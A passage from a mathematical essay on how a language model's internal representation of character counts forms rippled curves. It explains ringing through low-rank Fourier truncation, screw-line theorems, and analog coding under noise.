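Most of the finer groupings are too fragile to use anyway. Grivas and colleagues found that the set of readouts producing a given grouping becomes very small as the number of labels grows. With three or more labels to pick out, some of these sets were too small for software with a precision of 10⁻⁸ to find.

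Research on search engines draws the same distinction between what is possible and what is robust. These systems represent documents and queries as vectors and return the documents whose inner product with the query is highest. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) study how many dimensions are needed for every set of k items out of n to have a query that picks it out. Counting the threshold as a dimension, 2k + 1 are enough and, if n is at least 3k + 1, also necessary. But the construction that uses so few dimensions guarantees a margin of only (2n)⁻²ᵏ(2k)^(−1/4), which is about 10⁻¹⁵ for three counts out of 150. The largest margin possible in any number of dimensions is roughly 1/(2√k), or 0.29 for three counts. Getting within a constant factor of that maximum takes a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k).

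An earlier bound has a simpler proof. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) requires every chosen item to score at least 2γ higher than every other item. Queries for two different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap, and only a limited number of these balls fit in d dimensions. For three counts out of 150 and γ = 0.1, the bound gives at least six dimensions. The match with Haiku's six is a coincidence, since line breaking does not require a detector of counts 7, 42 and 97. The bound is also loose, since it requires only four dimensions for pairs out of 100 items, while Weller and colleagues needed more than 18 when they optimised the vectors directly. Part of that difference came from their training objective, because Bangachev and colleagues used a different objective and succeeded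 in far fewer dimensions.

### Reading the value itself

The function that researchers most often try to read is the value itself, and on a closed rippled curve this is surprisingly hard. Karkada and colleagues calculate how hard in their Proposition 4. They take L values evenly spaced around a circle, keep the R slowest harmonics and fit the best linear probe for the value. The probe can form any weighted sum of these harmonics, so the best it can do is the Fourier series of the function f(z) = z, cut off after R terms. For odd L, the error as a share of the variance is exactly

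ε² = 6/(L² − 1) × Σ 1/sin²(πn/L), summed from n = R + 1 to (L − 1)/2.

The error is at most about 0.61/R, so doubling the number of harmonics roughly halves it. For positions on a two-dimensional map, the bound shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of coordinates.

With 151 values, one harmonic gives an R² of 0.61 and three harmonics, which take six dimensions, give 0.83. Matching the 0.985 of Haiku's linear probe would take about 33 harmonics, or 66 dimensions. The probe can use the whole residual stream, but the main reason for the difference is that the circle is closed. Where its ends meet, the value has to jump from its maximum back to its minimum, and smooth waves approximate a jump badly. An open half circle matches Haiku's R² with a single coordinate, and adding a coordinate that oscillates three times as fast raises R² to 0.998. An open curve whose first coordinate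 changes slowly and whose later ones change faster can therefore make the value easy to read and give good resolution.

The proposition leaves out noise, so a weak harmonic helps as much as a strong one. Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on year embeddings from a model trained on Wikipedia. The error fell with each added component at about the predicted rate, until the number of components approached the number of training years and the probe began to overfit.

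That test is also evidence against the idea that linear readout causes the ripples. The Wikipedia model learns only from how often words occur near each other. It has no later layers that read a year from its vector, and its training doesn't reward making the year readable. Its vectors for years still lie on a rippled curve, and a linear probe can read the years from them.

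## Ringing as the result of squeezing a banded similarity matrix into few dimensions

The model's vectors for counts 30 characters apart point partly in opposite directions, while those for counts still further apart are similar again. Line breaking gives the model no reason to do either, and Gurnee and colleagues explain both as side effects of an approximation. Suppose each count's vector should ideally be similar to those of its neighbours and orthogonal to all the others. Vectors with these similarities exist, but they need many dimensions. In the closest approximation with five or six dimensions, the similarities ring, alternating between positive and negative as the counts get further apart.

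### The derivation on a circle

The mathematics is simplest when the N values are equally spaced around a circle, because a circle has no ends. We assume that the similarity of two values depends only on d, the number of steps between them the shorter way round, and write it as f(d), with f(0) = 1. Each row of the similarity matrix X is then the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, so X is a circulant matrix.

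Not every f is possible. For example, the similarity can't be 1 for all values within ten steps and 0 for the rest; it has to taper off. Unit vectors with similarity 1 are identical, so the vectors for values 1, 11 and 21 would all be identical. But the vectors for 1 and 21 are supposed to be orthogonal, because those values are more than ten steps apart.

Now take a wave that completes k whole cycles around the circle, so that value j gets the number cos(2πkj/N). Multiplying X by this list replaces each number with a weighted sum of the numbers around it. The numbers d steps before and d steps after have the same weight, f(d). Since cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b, the two together contribute a fixed multiple of the number in the middle. That holds everywhere on the circle, so the whole wave keeps its shape and only changes in size, by the factor

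λₖ = Σ f(d) cos(2πkd/N), summed over d = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

The wave is therefore an eigenvector of X with eigenvalue λₖ, and so is the sine wave with k cycles. The eigenvalues are the discrete Fourier transform of f, which measures how much of each frequency f contains. Karkada and colleagues prove the same result for grids of any dimension. The choice of f affects only the eigenvalues.

To fit the vectors into few dimensions, keep the largest eigenvalues and set the rest to zero. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other vectors in that many dimensions have inner products closer to X, if closeness means the sum of squared differences over all entries. When f has a single broad peak, the slow waves have the largest eigenvalues. Keeping the constant and the first K harmonics leaves

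f_K(d) = [λ₀ + 2λ₁ cos(2πd/N) + … + 2λ_K cos(2πKd/N)] / N.

Outside the band, f is zero only because slow and fast waves cancel there. Removing the fast waves leaves a sum that oscillates above and below zero, which is the ringing. The same slow waves make the curve ripple, because the coordinates of value j are √(2λₖ/N) cos(2πkj/N) and √(2λₖ/N) sin(2πkj/N) for each harmonic k that remains.

### 100 points in five dimensions

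For 100 points whose similarity falls linearly from 1 to 0 over ten steps, the constant vector has an eigenvalue of 10. The two waves of the first harmonic have eigenvalues of 9.68 each, those of the second 8.76, and those of the third 7.39. All 100 eigenvalues add up to the trace of X (the sum of its diagonal), which is 100. The five largest add up to 46.9, so five dimensions keep about 47% of the trace.

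The truncation also shortens every vector to a length of 0.68. Rescaling them all to length one gives the following similarity, where θ = 2πd/100:

0.213 + 0.413 cos θ + 0.374 cos 2θ.

| Steps apart | Ideal similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 40 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.17 |

The similarity crosses zero near 21 steps, is lowest near 29 and turns positive again just after 40. The central band is also much too wide. The ideal similarity falls to one half at five steps, while the five-dimensional version falls to one half between 12 and 13.

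The positive similarities on the far side of the circle depend on the constant term. PCA removes that term by subtracting the mean, and the similarity in this example then falls to −0.55 and recovers only to −0.05. At 50 steps the two harmonics have opposite signs, so without the constant term the similarity is positive only if the second harmonic is stronger than the first. The weight vectors of Haiku's probes should also sum to nearly zero, yet the similarity between distant ones becomes positive again. The circle example explains this recovery, but with these eigenvalues it doesn't explain why the similarity rises above zero.

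### The Dirichlet kernel and the Gibbs phenomenon

The narrowest possible band has similarity 1 at zero steps and 0 everywhere else. All the eigenvalues are then equal, so least squares has no preference between slow waves and fast ones. If we keep the slow ones anyway, each row becomes a multiple of

1 + 2 cos θ + … + 2 cos Kθ = sin((K + ½)θ) / sin(θ/2).

This function is the Dirichlet kernel. It has a central peak of height 2K + 1, reaches zero at θ = 2π/(2K + 1), and then alternates between negative and positive lobes that shrink towards the far side of the circle. For 100 points and K = 2, it crosses zero at 20 steps, falls to −0.25 times its peak height near 29 steps, and rises to +0.20 times its peak height at 50. The triangular band gave almost the same numbers.

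The resemblance arises because truncating the Fourier series of any function f is the same as blurring f with the Dirichlet kernel. The result is a sum of copies of the kernel, one centered at each separation and weighted by the value of f there. If f is a band much narrower than the kernel's central peak, this sum has nearly the same shape as the kernel itself. The number of harmonics therefore mostly sets the positions of the rings, and those positions reveal little about the network's target similarities.

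Gurnee and colleagues take the word "ringing" from signal processing and mention the Gibbs phenomenon as an example. The Gibbs phenomenon occurs when a sum of finitely many waves approximates a function with a jump. The sum overshoots next to the jump by about 9% of the jump's height, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but no shorter. The triangular band rings through the same mechanism, but it has no jump. Its eigenvalues shrink roughly as 1/k², and its ringing fades as dimensions are added. A band with a sudden drop at its edge would keep its overshoot, but the argument about values 1, 11 and 21 rules out the simplest band of that kind.

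### A number line with two ends

Character counts don't wrap around. If similarity still depends only on the difference between two counts, the matrix is Toeplitz, meaning it is constant along each diagonal. But counts near either end are missing neighbours on one side, so the cancellation that made every wave an eigenvector fails, and the eigenvectors are only approximately sines and cosines.

The approximation is good enough to produce loops in data that contain no cycles. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (hardmath123, 2020) applies PCA to random walks in a high-dimensional space and obtains spirals. Positions a few steps apart are close together, so the matrix of inner products is roughly Toeplitz and its main eigenvectors are roughly sinusoidal.

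Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out one case in detail. They put n points at equal steps on the interval from 0 to 1 and let the similarity of x and y be e^(−|x − y|). After centring, the approximate eigenvectors are of two kinds:

- sin(a(x − ½)), where a cot(a/2) = −1;
- cos(a(x − ½)) minus its mean, where tan(a/2) = a/(2 + 3a²).

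In both cases the eigenvalue is 1/(1 + a²) when the centred matrix is divided by 2n. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a sine with a ≈ 3.67, which completes 0.58 of a cycle over the interval. The next belongs to a cosine with a ≈ 6.39, which completes 1.02 cycles, and the two after that complete about 1.5 and 2. Each wave on an interval has its own eigenvalue and adds about half a cycle, whereas waves on a circle come in pairs with equal eigenvalues, and each new pair adds a whole cycle.

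The theorem also bounds the error at each point by (a + 2)/2n for the sines and (a + 4)/2n for the cosines. With 150 points, the bound for the first cosine is 0.035, which is larger than its eigenvalue of 0.024. The theorem therefore guarantees very little beyond the first mode for a sequence as short as Haiku's counts.

The ripple doesn't need exact sinusoids. Diaconis and colleagues cite a follow-up by Jan de Leeuw, who noticed that the exponential matrix is totally positive, meaning that every square submatrix has a non-negative determinant. By standard theory, the first eigenvector after centring can then be taken to rise steadily and the second to have a single peak, so plotting one against the other always gives a horseshoe.

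One example uses 669 votes cast by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. The distance between two members was measured by how often they voted differently. Large distances were then compressed, because only the small ones seemed reliable. The result was two horseshoes, one for each party, with members arranged along them roughly from left to right. No network was trained, and the only limit on dimensions came from plotting the data. An ordering of the members, plus a similarity measure that is informative only at close range, was enough to produce the curves.

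On an open line, ringing is less automatic than ripple. If we keep only the first three columns of the coordinates for the opening section's five values, whose similarities halve with every step, the cosine similarities of value 1 with values 1 to 5 become 1, 0.79, 0.23, 0.07 and 0.14. They rise again at the end, as in ringing, but never turn negative, because the original similarities fall slowly and leave a large shared component.

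### Points that attract and repel

Gurnee and colleagues also built a toy model with no target matrix. They simulated 100 points on a sphere, arranged in a ring so that the 100th is next to the first. Each point attracts its nearest neighbours in the order, six on either side in the example they show, and repels all the others. A little drag slows the points, and the program puts them back on the sphere after every time step. In six dimensions the points settle into a rippled loop, and their inner products show two rings.

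The published force law matches this description only loosely. The pull between points d steps apart is proportional to 1 − (d − 1)/2. Taken literally, this makes the pull zero for third neighbours and negative for the fourth to sixth, so those neighbours also repel each other. The ringing doesn't seem to depend on this, since Gurnee and colleagues report it over a range of widths for the attractive zone, but it does mean the zone's nominal width is only roughly comparable with Haiku's.

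On a sphere in ordinary three-dimensional space, the points settle into a curve like the seam of a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues recognise this shape in the loops and curves that Modell and colleagues found for colours, dates and years. The simulation can get stuck before it reaches this shape. A curve on an ordinary sphere can't pass through itself, so a tangled start may stay tangled. Starting with a wide attractive zone, which gives a great circle, and then narrowing the zone usually avoids the problem.

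In three dimensions, low-rank approximation gives a different curve because it keeps only the constant and one harmonic, which form a flat circle that doesn't pass through the origin. But a plot of three coordinates from a code with more dimensions can still look like a seam. For example, if the axes are cos θ, sin θ and cos 2θ, the curve is a circle that rises and dips twice, like the edge of a saddle. The plots of colours and dates show three principal components of vectors with thousands of coordinates, so we can't use them to tell the two models apart.

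A better test is whether a linear map can slide the curve along itself. In the Fourier code, a linear map can move each value's point to the next by rotating the plane of the first harmonic by a fixed angle, the plane of the second by twice that angle, and so on. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the curves from their simulation don't generally allow this. Haiku's boundary heads do slide the count curve along itself, so the Fourier code describes Haiku better on this point.

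### What happens as dimensions are added

The two models also differ in how ringing should change with the number of dimensions. These are the figures for the triangular band, with low-rank approximation and vectors rescaled to length one:

| Dimensions | Share of trace | First crosses zero | Lowest similarity | Next peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 33.6 steps | −0.32 at 50 | none |
| 5 | 47% | 20.8 | −0.22 at 29 | 0.17 at 50 |
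| 7 | 62% | 15.5 | −0.17 at 21 | 0.12 at 36 |
| 11 | 81% | 11.5 | −0.09 at 15 | 0.06 at 23 |
| 19 | 91% | 11.7 | −0.01 at 13 | under 0.01 |

Adding dimensions produces more rings, which are weaker and closer together. The rings have almost gone by 19 dimensions, and with all 100 the band is reproduced exactly. Gurnee and colleagues report that adding dimensions in the simulation increases both the curvature and the amount of ringing. Their result is consistent with this model if "amount" means the number of rings, but conflicts with it if "amount" means their height, at least over the three to eight dimensions that the simulation covers.

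The likely reason is that low-rank approximation stops separating two distant values once they are orthogonal, because they then match the target. Extra dimensions go towards making the remaining pairs orthogonal as well. The simulated points, however, keep repelling each other past a right angle. Ringing therefore comes from having too few dimensions in the matrix approximation, but in the simulation it increases with the number of dimensions.

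Both models predict that a narrower band rings more when the number of dimensions is fixed. In five dimensions, a triangular band that reaches zero at 20 steps gives a low of −0.12 and a far peak of 0.10, while one that reaches zero at 10 steps gives −0.22 and 0.17. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in Haiku when they trained probes after each of the first four layers. From layer to layer, the similarity curves became more sharply peaked and the secondary rings grew. This fits the prediction, provided the later layers don't also spread the count over many more dimensions, which would weaken the rings in the low-rank model.

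The table also shows why the minor components are easy to underrate. Going from five dimensions to eleven lowers the similarity at ten steps from 0.66 to 0.11, even though each added coordinate is smaller than the first five. Olah made a related point in the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2024. A curve may have a clean shape in its first few components, and the others may look like noise but be what gives the points the right distances.

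### Ringing as interference between features

Ten dictionary features cover Haiku's counts, each active over its own range. Ten directions can't all be orthogonal in six dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. Gurnee and colleagues identify ringing with this interference.

Olah and Batson had tested the idea on a small network in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. They arranged many features around a circle. Each training example has an angle θ and a strength m, and the feature at angle φ has the value m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if φ is close enough to θ for the cosine to be positive, and zero otherwise. The length scale ℓ sets the width of the band. The network has to compress the features into a few dimensions and then recover them, setting negative numbers to zero in the last step. Olah and Batson saw signs of the circle breaking up into discrete units, which they called emergent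 discretization, but warned that at the smallest length scale this might just be a training failure.

That last step removes the negative similarities, so they do no harm. The far positive band remains, but a threshold can remove it too. In the five-dimensional example, subtracting 0.18 and then setting negative numbers to zero leaves a response only within about 17 steps of the right value. The wide central band is then a bigger problem than the rings. The attention scores of Haiku's boundary heads also ring, but softmax suppresses the rings because it makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. If the best match scores 10 and a distant ring scores 1.7, the best match gets about 4,000 times the weight.

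Interference also affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call connections that exist only because features share dimensions "interference weights". One definition is the difference between the network's actual weights and those it would have with unlimited dimensions. Another counts a weight as interference if removing it does not increase the loss. They trained two networks with different random starts to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights agreed between the networks while the interference weights were independent, although longer training gave the interference more structure. They describe this work as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

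Ringing is interference under the definition based on unlimited room, but it is unusually orderly because the band and the number of dimensions determine it. Two networks that share both should have the same rings. Testing whether ringing does any damage requires the definition based on loss. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies that definition to a one-layer transformer. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection only makes predictions worse. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by just 0.01 nats. A comparable experiment on ringing would remove the connections between distant counts and measure whether line breaking gets worse.

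### What "optimal" means here

Gurnee and colleagues call rippled representations optimal. In the matrix model, this means that no other vectors in the same number of dimensions have inner products closer to the target similarities, in total squared error. The derivation assumes that the target is a narrow band and doesn't explain why a network would benefit from one. If the target were instead ½ + ½ cos θ, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 on the opposite side of the circle, three dimensions would reproduce it perfectly and there would be no ringing.

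Squared error over the matrix is also a strange measure of how well a model can break lines. In the example, 81 of the 100 entries in each row are zeros outside the band, and an error of 0.2 has the same weight wherever it occurs. For a language model, it matters a great deal whether the error confuses two counts and whether those counts are near the end of a line. Least squares keeps the slow waves because they have the largest eigenvalues, but the fast waves separate neighbouring counts.

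Suppose the code keeps the constant but uses the second and third harmonics instead of the first and second, all with equal weight. It still has five dimensions and vectors of length one, but neighbouring points are now about 1.6 times as far apart as in the least-squares solution. The similarity between distant points never exceeds 0.49, so one part of the circle is unlikely to be mistaken for another unless the noise is large. This code approximates the banded matrix less closely, but it could well be better for a model that has to tell 42 characters from 43.

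If the target is banded and the number of dimensions is limited, ripple and ringing follow, wherever the band came from. Karkada and colleagues apply the same kind of eigenvalue calculation to similarities taken from word statistics. For values on an open line whose similarity falls by a factor of e over a distance σ, they find waves with coordinates of size √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), where k is now the wave's frequency in radians per unit of distance. Fast waves get small coordinates here too, because the statistics contain little of them, even though there is no demand for resolution.

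## Helices in Hilbert space: embeddings in which every shift is a rigid motion

The derivation of ringing assumed that the values lie on a circle and that the similarity of two values depends only on the number of steps between them. It followed that the curve consists of waves. Character counts lie on a line instead, and von Neumann and Schoenberg (1941), in *Fourier integrals and metric geometry*, found every curve that meets the corresponding condition for a line. These curves also consist of waves, with one addition.

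A continuous curve x(t), where t is the encoded number, is a screw line if the distance between x(s) and x(t) depends only on t − s. The curve may lie in a Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions but in which lengths, angles and Pythagoras' theorem work as usual. Adding the same amount to every t moves each point along the curve without changing the distances between points, so the curve slides along itself as a rigid body, like a screw turning in its thread.

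The ordinary helix x(t) = (cos t, sin t, t), which Suzuki (2026), in *Analytic Theories Around the Simplest Screw*, uses as a running example, has this property. The squared distance between two of its points is

(cos t − cos s)² + (sin t − sin s)² + (t − s)² = 2 − 2 cos(t − s) + (t − s)².

The inner products of the helix (cos t, sin t, t) equal cos(t − s) + st, so unlike its distances, they change when s and t both grow by the same amount. Subtracting the mean, as in PCA, can also give equally distant pairs different cosine similarities. If we place values evenly on a half circle of radius 1, from 0 to 180 degrees, and subtract their mean, the points at 0 and 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of −0.54, and the points at 45 and 135 degrees have one of −0.98, although both pairs are 1.41 apart. A similarity matrix can therefore look irregular even when the curve is an exact piece of a screw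 line, so distances are a better test of whether it is one.

### The theorem of 1941

Write D(d) for the distance between two points whose parameters differ by d. By von Neumann and Schoenberg's theorem, a screw line with these distances exists if and only if

D(d)² = ∫ sin²(ud)/u² dμ(u), integrated over u from 0 to ∞,

where μ is a positive measure and the integral of 1/u² dμ(u) from 1 to ∞ is finite.

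The variable u is a frequency, and μ gives each frequency, or range of frequencies, a non-negative weight. If a point moves at speed 1 around a circle of radius 1/(2u), then after d units it has turned through an angle of 2ud, and its squared straight-line distance from the start is sin²(ud)/u². The formula therefore adds up squared distances on many circles, each in its own plane at right angles to the others. A weight of m at some frequency multiplies the radius of the corresponding circle by √m.

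As u approaches zero, the circle grows, its arc straightens, and sin²(ud)/u² approaches d². A weight at u = 0 therefore contributes a straight line, the curve's drift. For the ordinary helix, μ has weight 1 at both u = 0 and u = ½. The total weight, here 2, is the squared speed of the whole curve. The condition on large u keeps the sum of the fast circles' squared radii finite.

Half of the proof constructs the curve from the weights. A point goes round all the circles at once, and also drifts along a straight line if μ has weight at zero. The squared distances add up to the formula by Pythagoras' theorem.

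The other half starts from any screw line. Shifting t by r preserves every distance on the curve, so it extends to a rigid motion of the space that the curve spans, a rotation U_r followed by a translation. Shifting by r and then by s is the same as shifting by r + s, so the rotations combine in the same way. *A Panorama of Positivity* (Belton, Guillot and colleagues, 2019) recounts that von Neumann then applied Stone's theorem, which breaks up any continuous family of this kind into rotations at constant speed. In finitely many dimensions, the space splits into perpendicular planes, each turning at its own fixed rate, and a remainder that doesn't turn. In a turning plane, the curve can only go round a circle. In the remainder, only the translation is left, so the curve moves in a straight line at constant speed. With infinitely many dimensions, the frequencies can form a continuous range,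 which is why the formula has an integral.

The theorem rules out some distance functions that seem reasonable. For example, no code can make the distance between two values equal their difference up to a ceiling of 1. The values 0, ½ and 1 would have to lie on a straight line, and so would ½, 1 and 1½. Both lines pass through ½ and 1, so they are the same line, and 0 and 1½ would be 1½ apart, which is above the ceiling. The squared distance, however, can equal the difference up to a ceiling of 1. The points can then be vectors of equal length with the triangular band of similarities from the previous section.

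A test that Belton and colleagues trace to Menger and Schoenberg also works for any finite set of points, with or without shift invariance. If one point is chosen as the origin and labelled 0, the inner product of points j and k must be ½(D(0, j)² + D(0, k)² − D(j, k)²). The distances fit into a Hilbert space exactly when the matrix of these inner products has no negative eigenvalues, and the number of positive eigenvalues is the number of dimensions needed.

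### Bounded codes and Bochner's theorem

Activation vectors are bounded, and a straight line travelled at constant speed eventually leaves any bounded region, so the curve can't drift and only the circles remain. If their common centre is the origin, the inner product K(d) of two points also depends only on the difference d, and D(d)² = 2K(0) − 2K(d).

Bochner had described all such functions in 1933. By his theorem, a continuous function K can be a shift-invariant inner product if and only if

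K(d) = ∫ cos(ωd) dν(ω)

for some positive measure ν with a finite total. Here ω is the angle through which a circle turns per unit of the encoded value, so it is twice the u of the earlier formula. The weight of ν at each frequency is the squared radius of the circle. A weight at ω = 0 is a component that all the vectors share, not a drift.

Kar and Karnick (2018), in *On Translation Invariant Kernels and Screw Functions*, derive Bochner's theorem from von Neumann and Schoenberg's 1941 theorem. They replace sin²(ud) with ½(1 − cos 2ud) and split the integral into a constant and a sum of cosines. The split is valid only if both parts are finite. Von Neumann and Schoenberg had proved that at large separations the squared distance keeps returning to at least about half of ∫ dμ(u)/u², so both parts are finite when the curve is bounded.

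The two theorems are not equivalent, because Bochner's covers only bounded curves. On the straight line x(t) = t, distances are shift-invariant but the inner product st is not, so there is no K to apply his theorem to. Von Neumann and Schoenberg's theorem can still be derived from Bochner's with the help of another theorem of Schoenberg's, which Belton and colleagues also present. Kar and Karnick's conclusion that no such derivation is possible holds only for the direct translation between K and D. By Schoenberg's other theorem, distances D fit into a Hilbert space exactly when the function exp(−λ²D²) is a possible table of inner products for every λ. Bochner's theorem applies to each of these functions. As λ shrinks to zero, (1 − exp(−λ²D²))/λ² approaches D², and the straight-line drift arises as a limit of ever slower and larger circles.

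### What is left in finitely many dimensions

In finitely many dimensions, only finitely many frequencies can have any weight. Each circle takes two dimensions and a drift takes one. Apart from the choice of axes and origin, the most general shift-invariant code for a number z is therefore

x(z) = (r₁ cos ω₁z, r₁ sin ω₁z, …, r_K cos ω_Kz, r_K sin ω_Kz, vz),

with v = 0 if the code is bounded.

Screw lines are a very restricted family. In three dimensions they include only straight lines, circles and ordinary helices, so the baseball seam from the particle simulation is not a screw line. A bounded screw line that spans six dimensions combines three circular motions. Three radii and three frequencies describe it completely, whereas an arbitrary arrangement of 150 points in six dimensions takes 900 coordinates.

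The curve closes up if its frequencies are all multiples of a common frequency, but they need not be. Otherwise it never meets itself, because if two values τ apart had the same vector, every other pair τ apart would too, and the whole curve would repeat.

### Two curves that need infinitely many dimensions

In the Wiener helix, squared distance equals separation, so D(d)² = |d|. The whole-number version represents n by a list of n ones followed by zeros. The lists for 3 and 7 differ in four places, so their squared distance is 4. Each step from one number to the next changes a different coordinate, so all the steps are at right angles to one another. The continuous version represents t by the function that is 1 between 0 and t and 0 elsewhere, and squared distance is the area under the squared difference between two functions. Any three points on the curve form a right-angled triangle.

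Kahane (2007), in *A Brownian quasi-helix in R^4, built from an automatic sequence*, explains the connection with Brownian motion, the standard model of a particle jostled in a liquid. The particle's position at each time is a random quantity. If we measure the distance between two such quantities by their root-mean-square difference, the positions over time trace out a Wiener helix. The helix isn't random, and Kahane calls it very regular, unlike the particle's jagged individual paths.

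A step of 0.01 along the Wiener helix has length 0.1, and a step of 0.0001 has length 0.01. The ratio of length to step size grows without limit as the steps shrink, so the curve has no finite speed and no tangent anywhere. In the 1941 formula, μ has a constant density of 2/π over all frequencies, so its total weight is infinite.

As a code, the Wiener helix has excellent resolution, but it needs 149 dimensions for 150 counts. Far fewer dimensions are enough if the distances only have to be roughly right. Kahane builds a curve in four dimensions by stepping along four perpendicular axes in turn, forwards or backwards according to a fixed sequence of signs. The ratio of distance to the square root of separation stays between two positive constants, though the bounds are not very tight. After 17 steps, the curve is 5 from its start, compared with 4.12 for the Wiener helix. Points 22 and 42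 are only 2 apart, compared with 4.47 on the helix. Kahane had shown earlier that such curves can come as close to the true distances as desired if the number of dimensions is large enough. However, a general shift no longer moves the curve rigidly.

The Gaussian kernel, K(d) = exp(−d²/2σ²), gives a much smoother curve. Values much less than σ apart have nearly the same vector, and values more than 3σ apart have almost orthogonal vectors. The Fourier transform of a Gaussian is another Gaussian, so by Bochner's theorem the frequencies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/σ. Every frequency has some weight, so the curve strictly needs infinitely many dimensions, but the high-frequency circles are tiny.

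A few dimensions hold the code much better when the curve is smoother. For 150 values around a circle and a Gaussian similarity with σ = 10 steps, the constant and the first five harmonics (eleven dimensions in all) contain 98% of each vector's squared length. With the exponential similarity exp(−|d|/10), they contain only 74%. Over short distances the exponential curve behaves like a Wiener helix, with squared distance proportional to separation, so the higher harmonics contain more of each vector's squared length.

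### Adding a constant by turning

Take a bounded screw line in finitely many dimensions, with its centre at the origin. Adding a to the value turns the k-th circle by the angle ω_k a, whatever the value was. So

x(z + a) = R_a x(z),

where the matrix R_a combines these rotations and depends on a but not on z. A layer with fixed weights can therefore add 5 to a number without first working out which number it has. If the code has a drift, the layer must also add a constant vector.

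The boundary head that Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku uses such a shift to align each count i with a slightly larger line width, i + ε. If both curves were exact screw lines with matching circles, the head's score for a count i and a width k would be K(i + ε − k). This score would depend only on k − i, the number of characters remaining, and would peak when ε remain. The same weights would work at character 42 of a 50-character line and at character 142 of a 150-character line.

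A score of this form is symmetric about its peak, so one head's output doesn't distinguish slightly more than ε remaining characters from slightly fewer. In Gurnee and colleagues' example, one boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates all the values.

Generic winding curves don't allow this kind of shift. A linear map in six dimensions is determined by its effect on six independent vectors, so requiring it to move counts 1 to 6 onto counts 2 to 7 fixes the whole map. The same map must then move each later count onto the next, for 143 more steps up to count 150. It does this on a screw line, but there is no reason it would on an arbitrary curve.

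Shifts of the banded code on a circle remain rigid motions after the code is reduced to a few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that replacing every value with the next one leaves the similarity matrix unchanged, so it preserves the spaces spanned by eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues. The argument requires keeping the sine and cosine of each harmonic together. Six dimensions that held the constant, two full harmonics and only the sine or cosine of a third would not have an exact linear shift.

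However, a head only requires the shift to be a linear map, which is a weaker condition than being a rigid motion. The polynomial code (1, z, z²) meets this condition, because (z + 1)² = z² + 2z + 1, even though its neighbouring points get further apart as z grows. So does an ellipse such as (2 cos z, sin z). The boundary head is therefore evidence that a linear map shifts Haiku's count curve along itself, at least approximately, but not that the curve is a screw line. If a finite-dimensional code has a linear shift and stays bounded over all real numbers, its coordinates must be sines, cosines and constants. This doesn't rule out a polynomial code for Haiku's counts, because they cover a short range, where polynomials are bounded too.

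### Ends, limited range and dilation

A count can't go below zero, and Gurnee and colleagues measured Haiku's curve only up to 150, so any shift pushes some points off the end. The mathematician Mark Krein defined screw arcs for this case. They are curves on an interval that meet the screw-line condition whenever all the shifted points stay within the interval. Suzuki explains that every screw arc extends to at least one full screw line, so restricting the curve to an interval doesn't allow any new kinds of curve.

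Measuring distances over a limited range can leave the frequencies ambiguous. Suppose the squared distance between any two counts from 0 to 150 equals their difference. For differences above 150, the squared distance could keep growing, as on the Wiener helix, level off at 150, as with a triangular band, or fall back to zero at a difference of 300, which would make the curve a closed loop. All three curves are screw lines and agree on every measured pair, but their frequencies differ. The Wiener helix uses all frequencies equally, while the loop uses only odd multiples of its lowest frequency.

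An exact curve in finitely many dimensions doesn't have this freedom, because any stretch of a sum of finitely many waves determines the rest. But real activations are noisy, which makes it hard to tell a drift from a slow circle, since an arc of 30 degrees departs from a straight line by less than 7% of its length. This is another reason to be cautious about the period of about 155 characters that researchers found in open models using texts 150 characters wide.

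Dilation violates shift invariance more directly. Haiku's tuning curves widen as the count grows, which suggests that counts 110 and 115 are closer together than counts 10 and 15. The curve could still be a screw line in some nonlinear function of the count, such as its logarithm. In the logarithmic case, a fixed rotation would multiply the count instead of adding to it, so a rotation that moved 45 to 50 would also move 135 to 150. A head that used this rotation would respond 5 characters before the end of a 50-character line and 15 characters before the end of a 150-character line.

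In Haiku the distortion seems to be moderate. Gurnee and colleagues found that Fourier components of the count curve explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, even though the Fourier components don't account for dilation. Ellipses would score as well as circles on this measure, so the result is better evidence for an approximately linear shift than for a rigid one.

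## Curves as analog codes: stretching, folding and the threshold effect

A radio engineer can send one number over a noisy channel by computing several numbers from it and sending those instead. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, which traces a curve as the original number varies. Noise moves the received point off the curve, and the receiver must estimate the original point. *Communication in the Presence of Noise* (Shannon, 1949) described transmission in these geometric terms, and Vladimir Kotelnikov developed a theory of the errors at about the same time, so engineers call such codes Shannon–Kotelnikov mappings. An activation vector that holds a character count raises the same design problem of finding a curve that minimizes the error caused by noise.

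### Weak noise

Suppose noise adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the point x(u), and the receiver estimates u by finding the point on the curve nearest to the received vector. For this kind of noise, the result is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of u that makes the received vector most probable.

If the noise is weak, only a short stretch of the curve matters, and that stretch is nearly straight: x(u + δ) ≈ x(u) + δx′(u). Noise at right angles to the curve doesn't change which point is nearest. Noise along the curve has variance σ² and shifts the estimate by its own length. The curve covers a distance |x′(u)| per unit of u, which is its speed, so an error in distance becomes an error in u when we divide by the speed:

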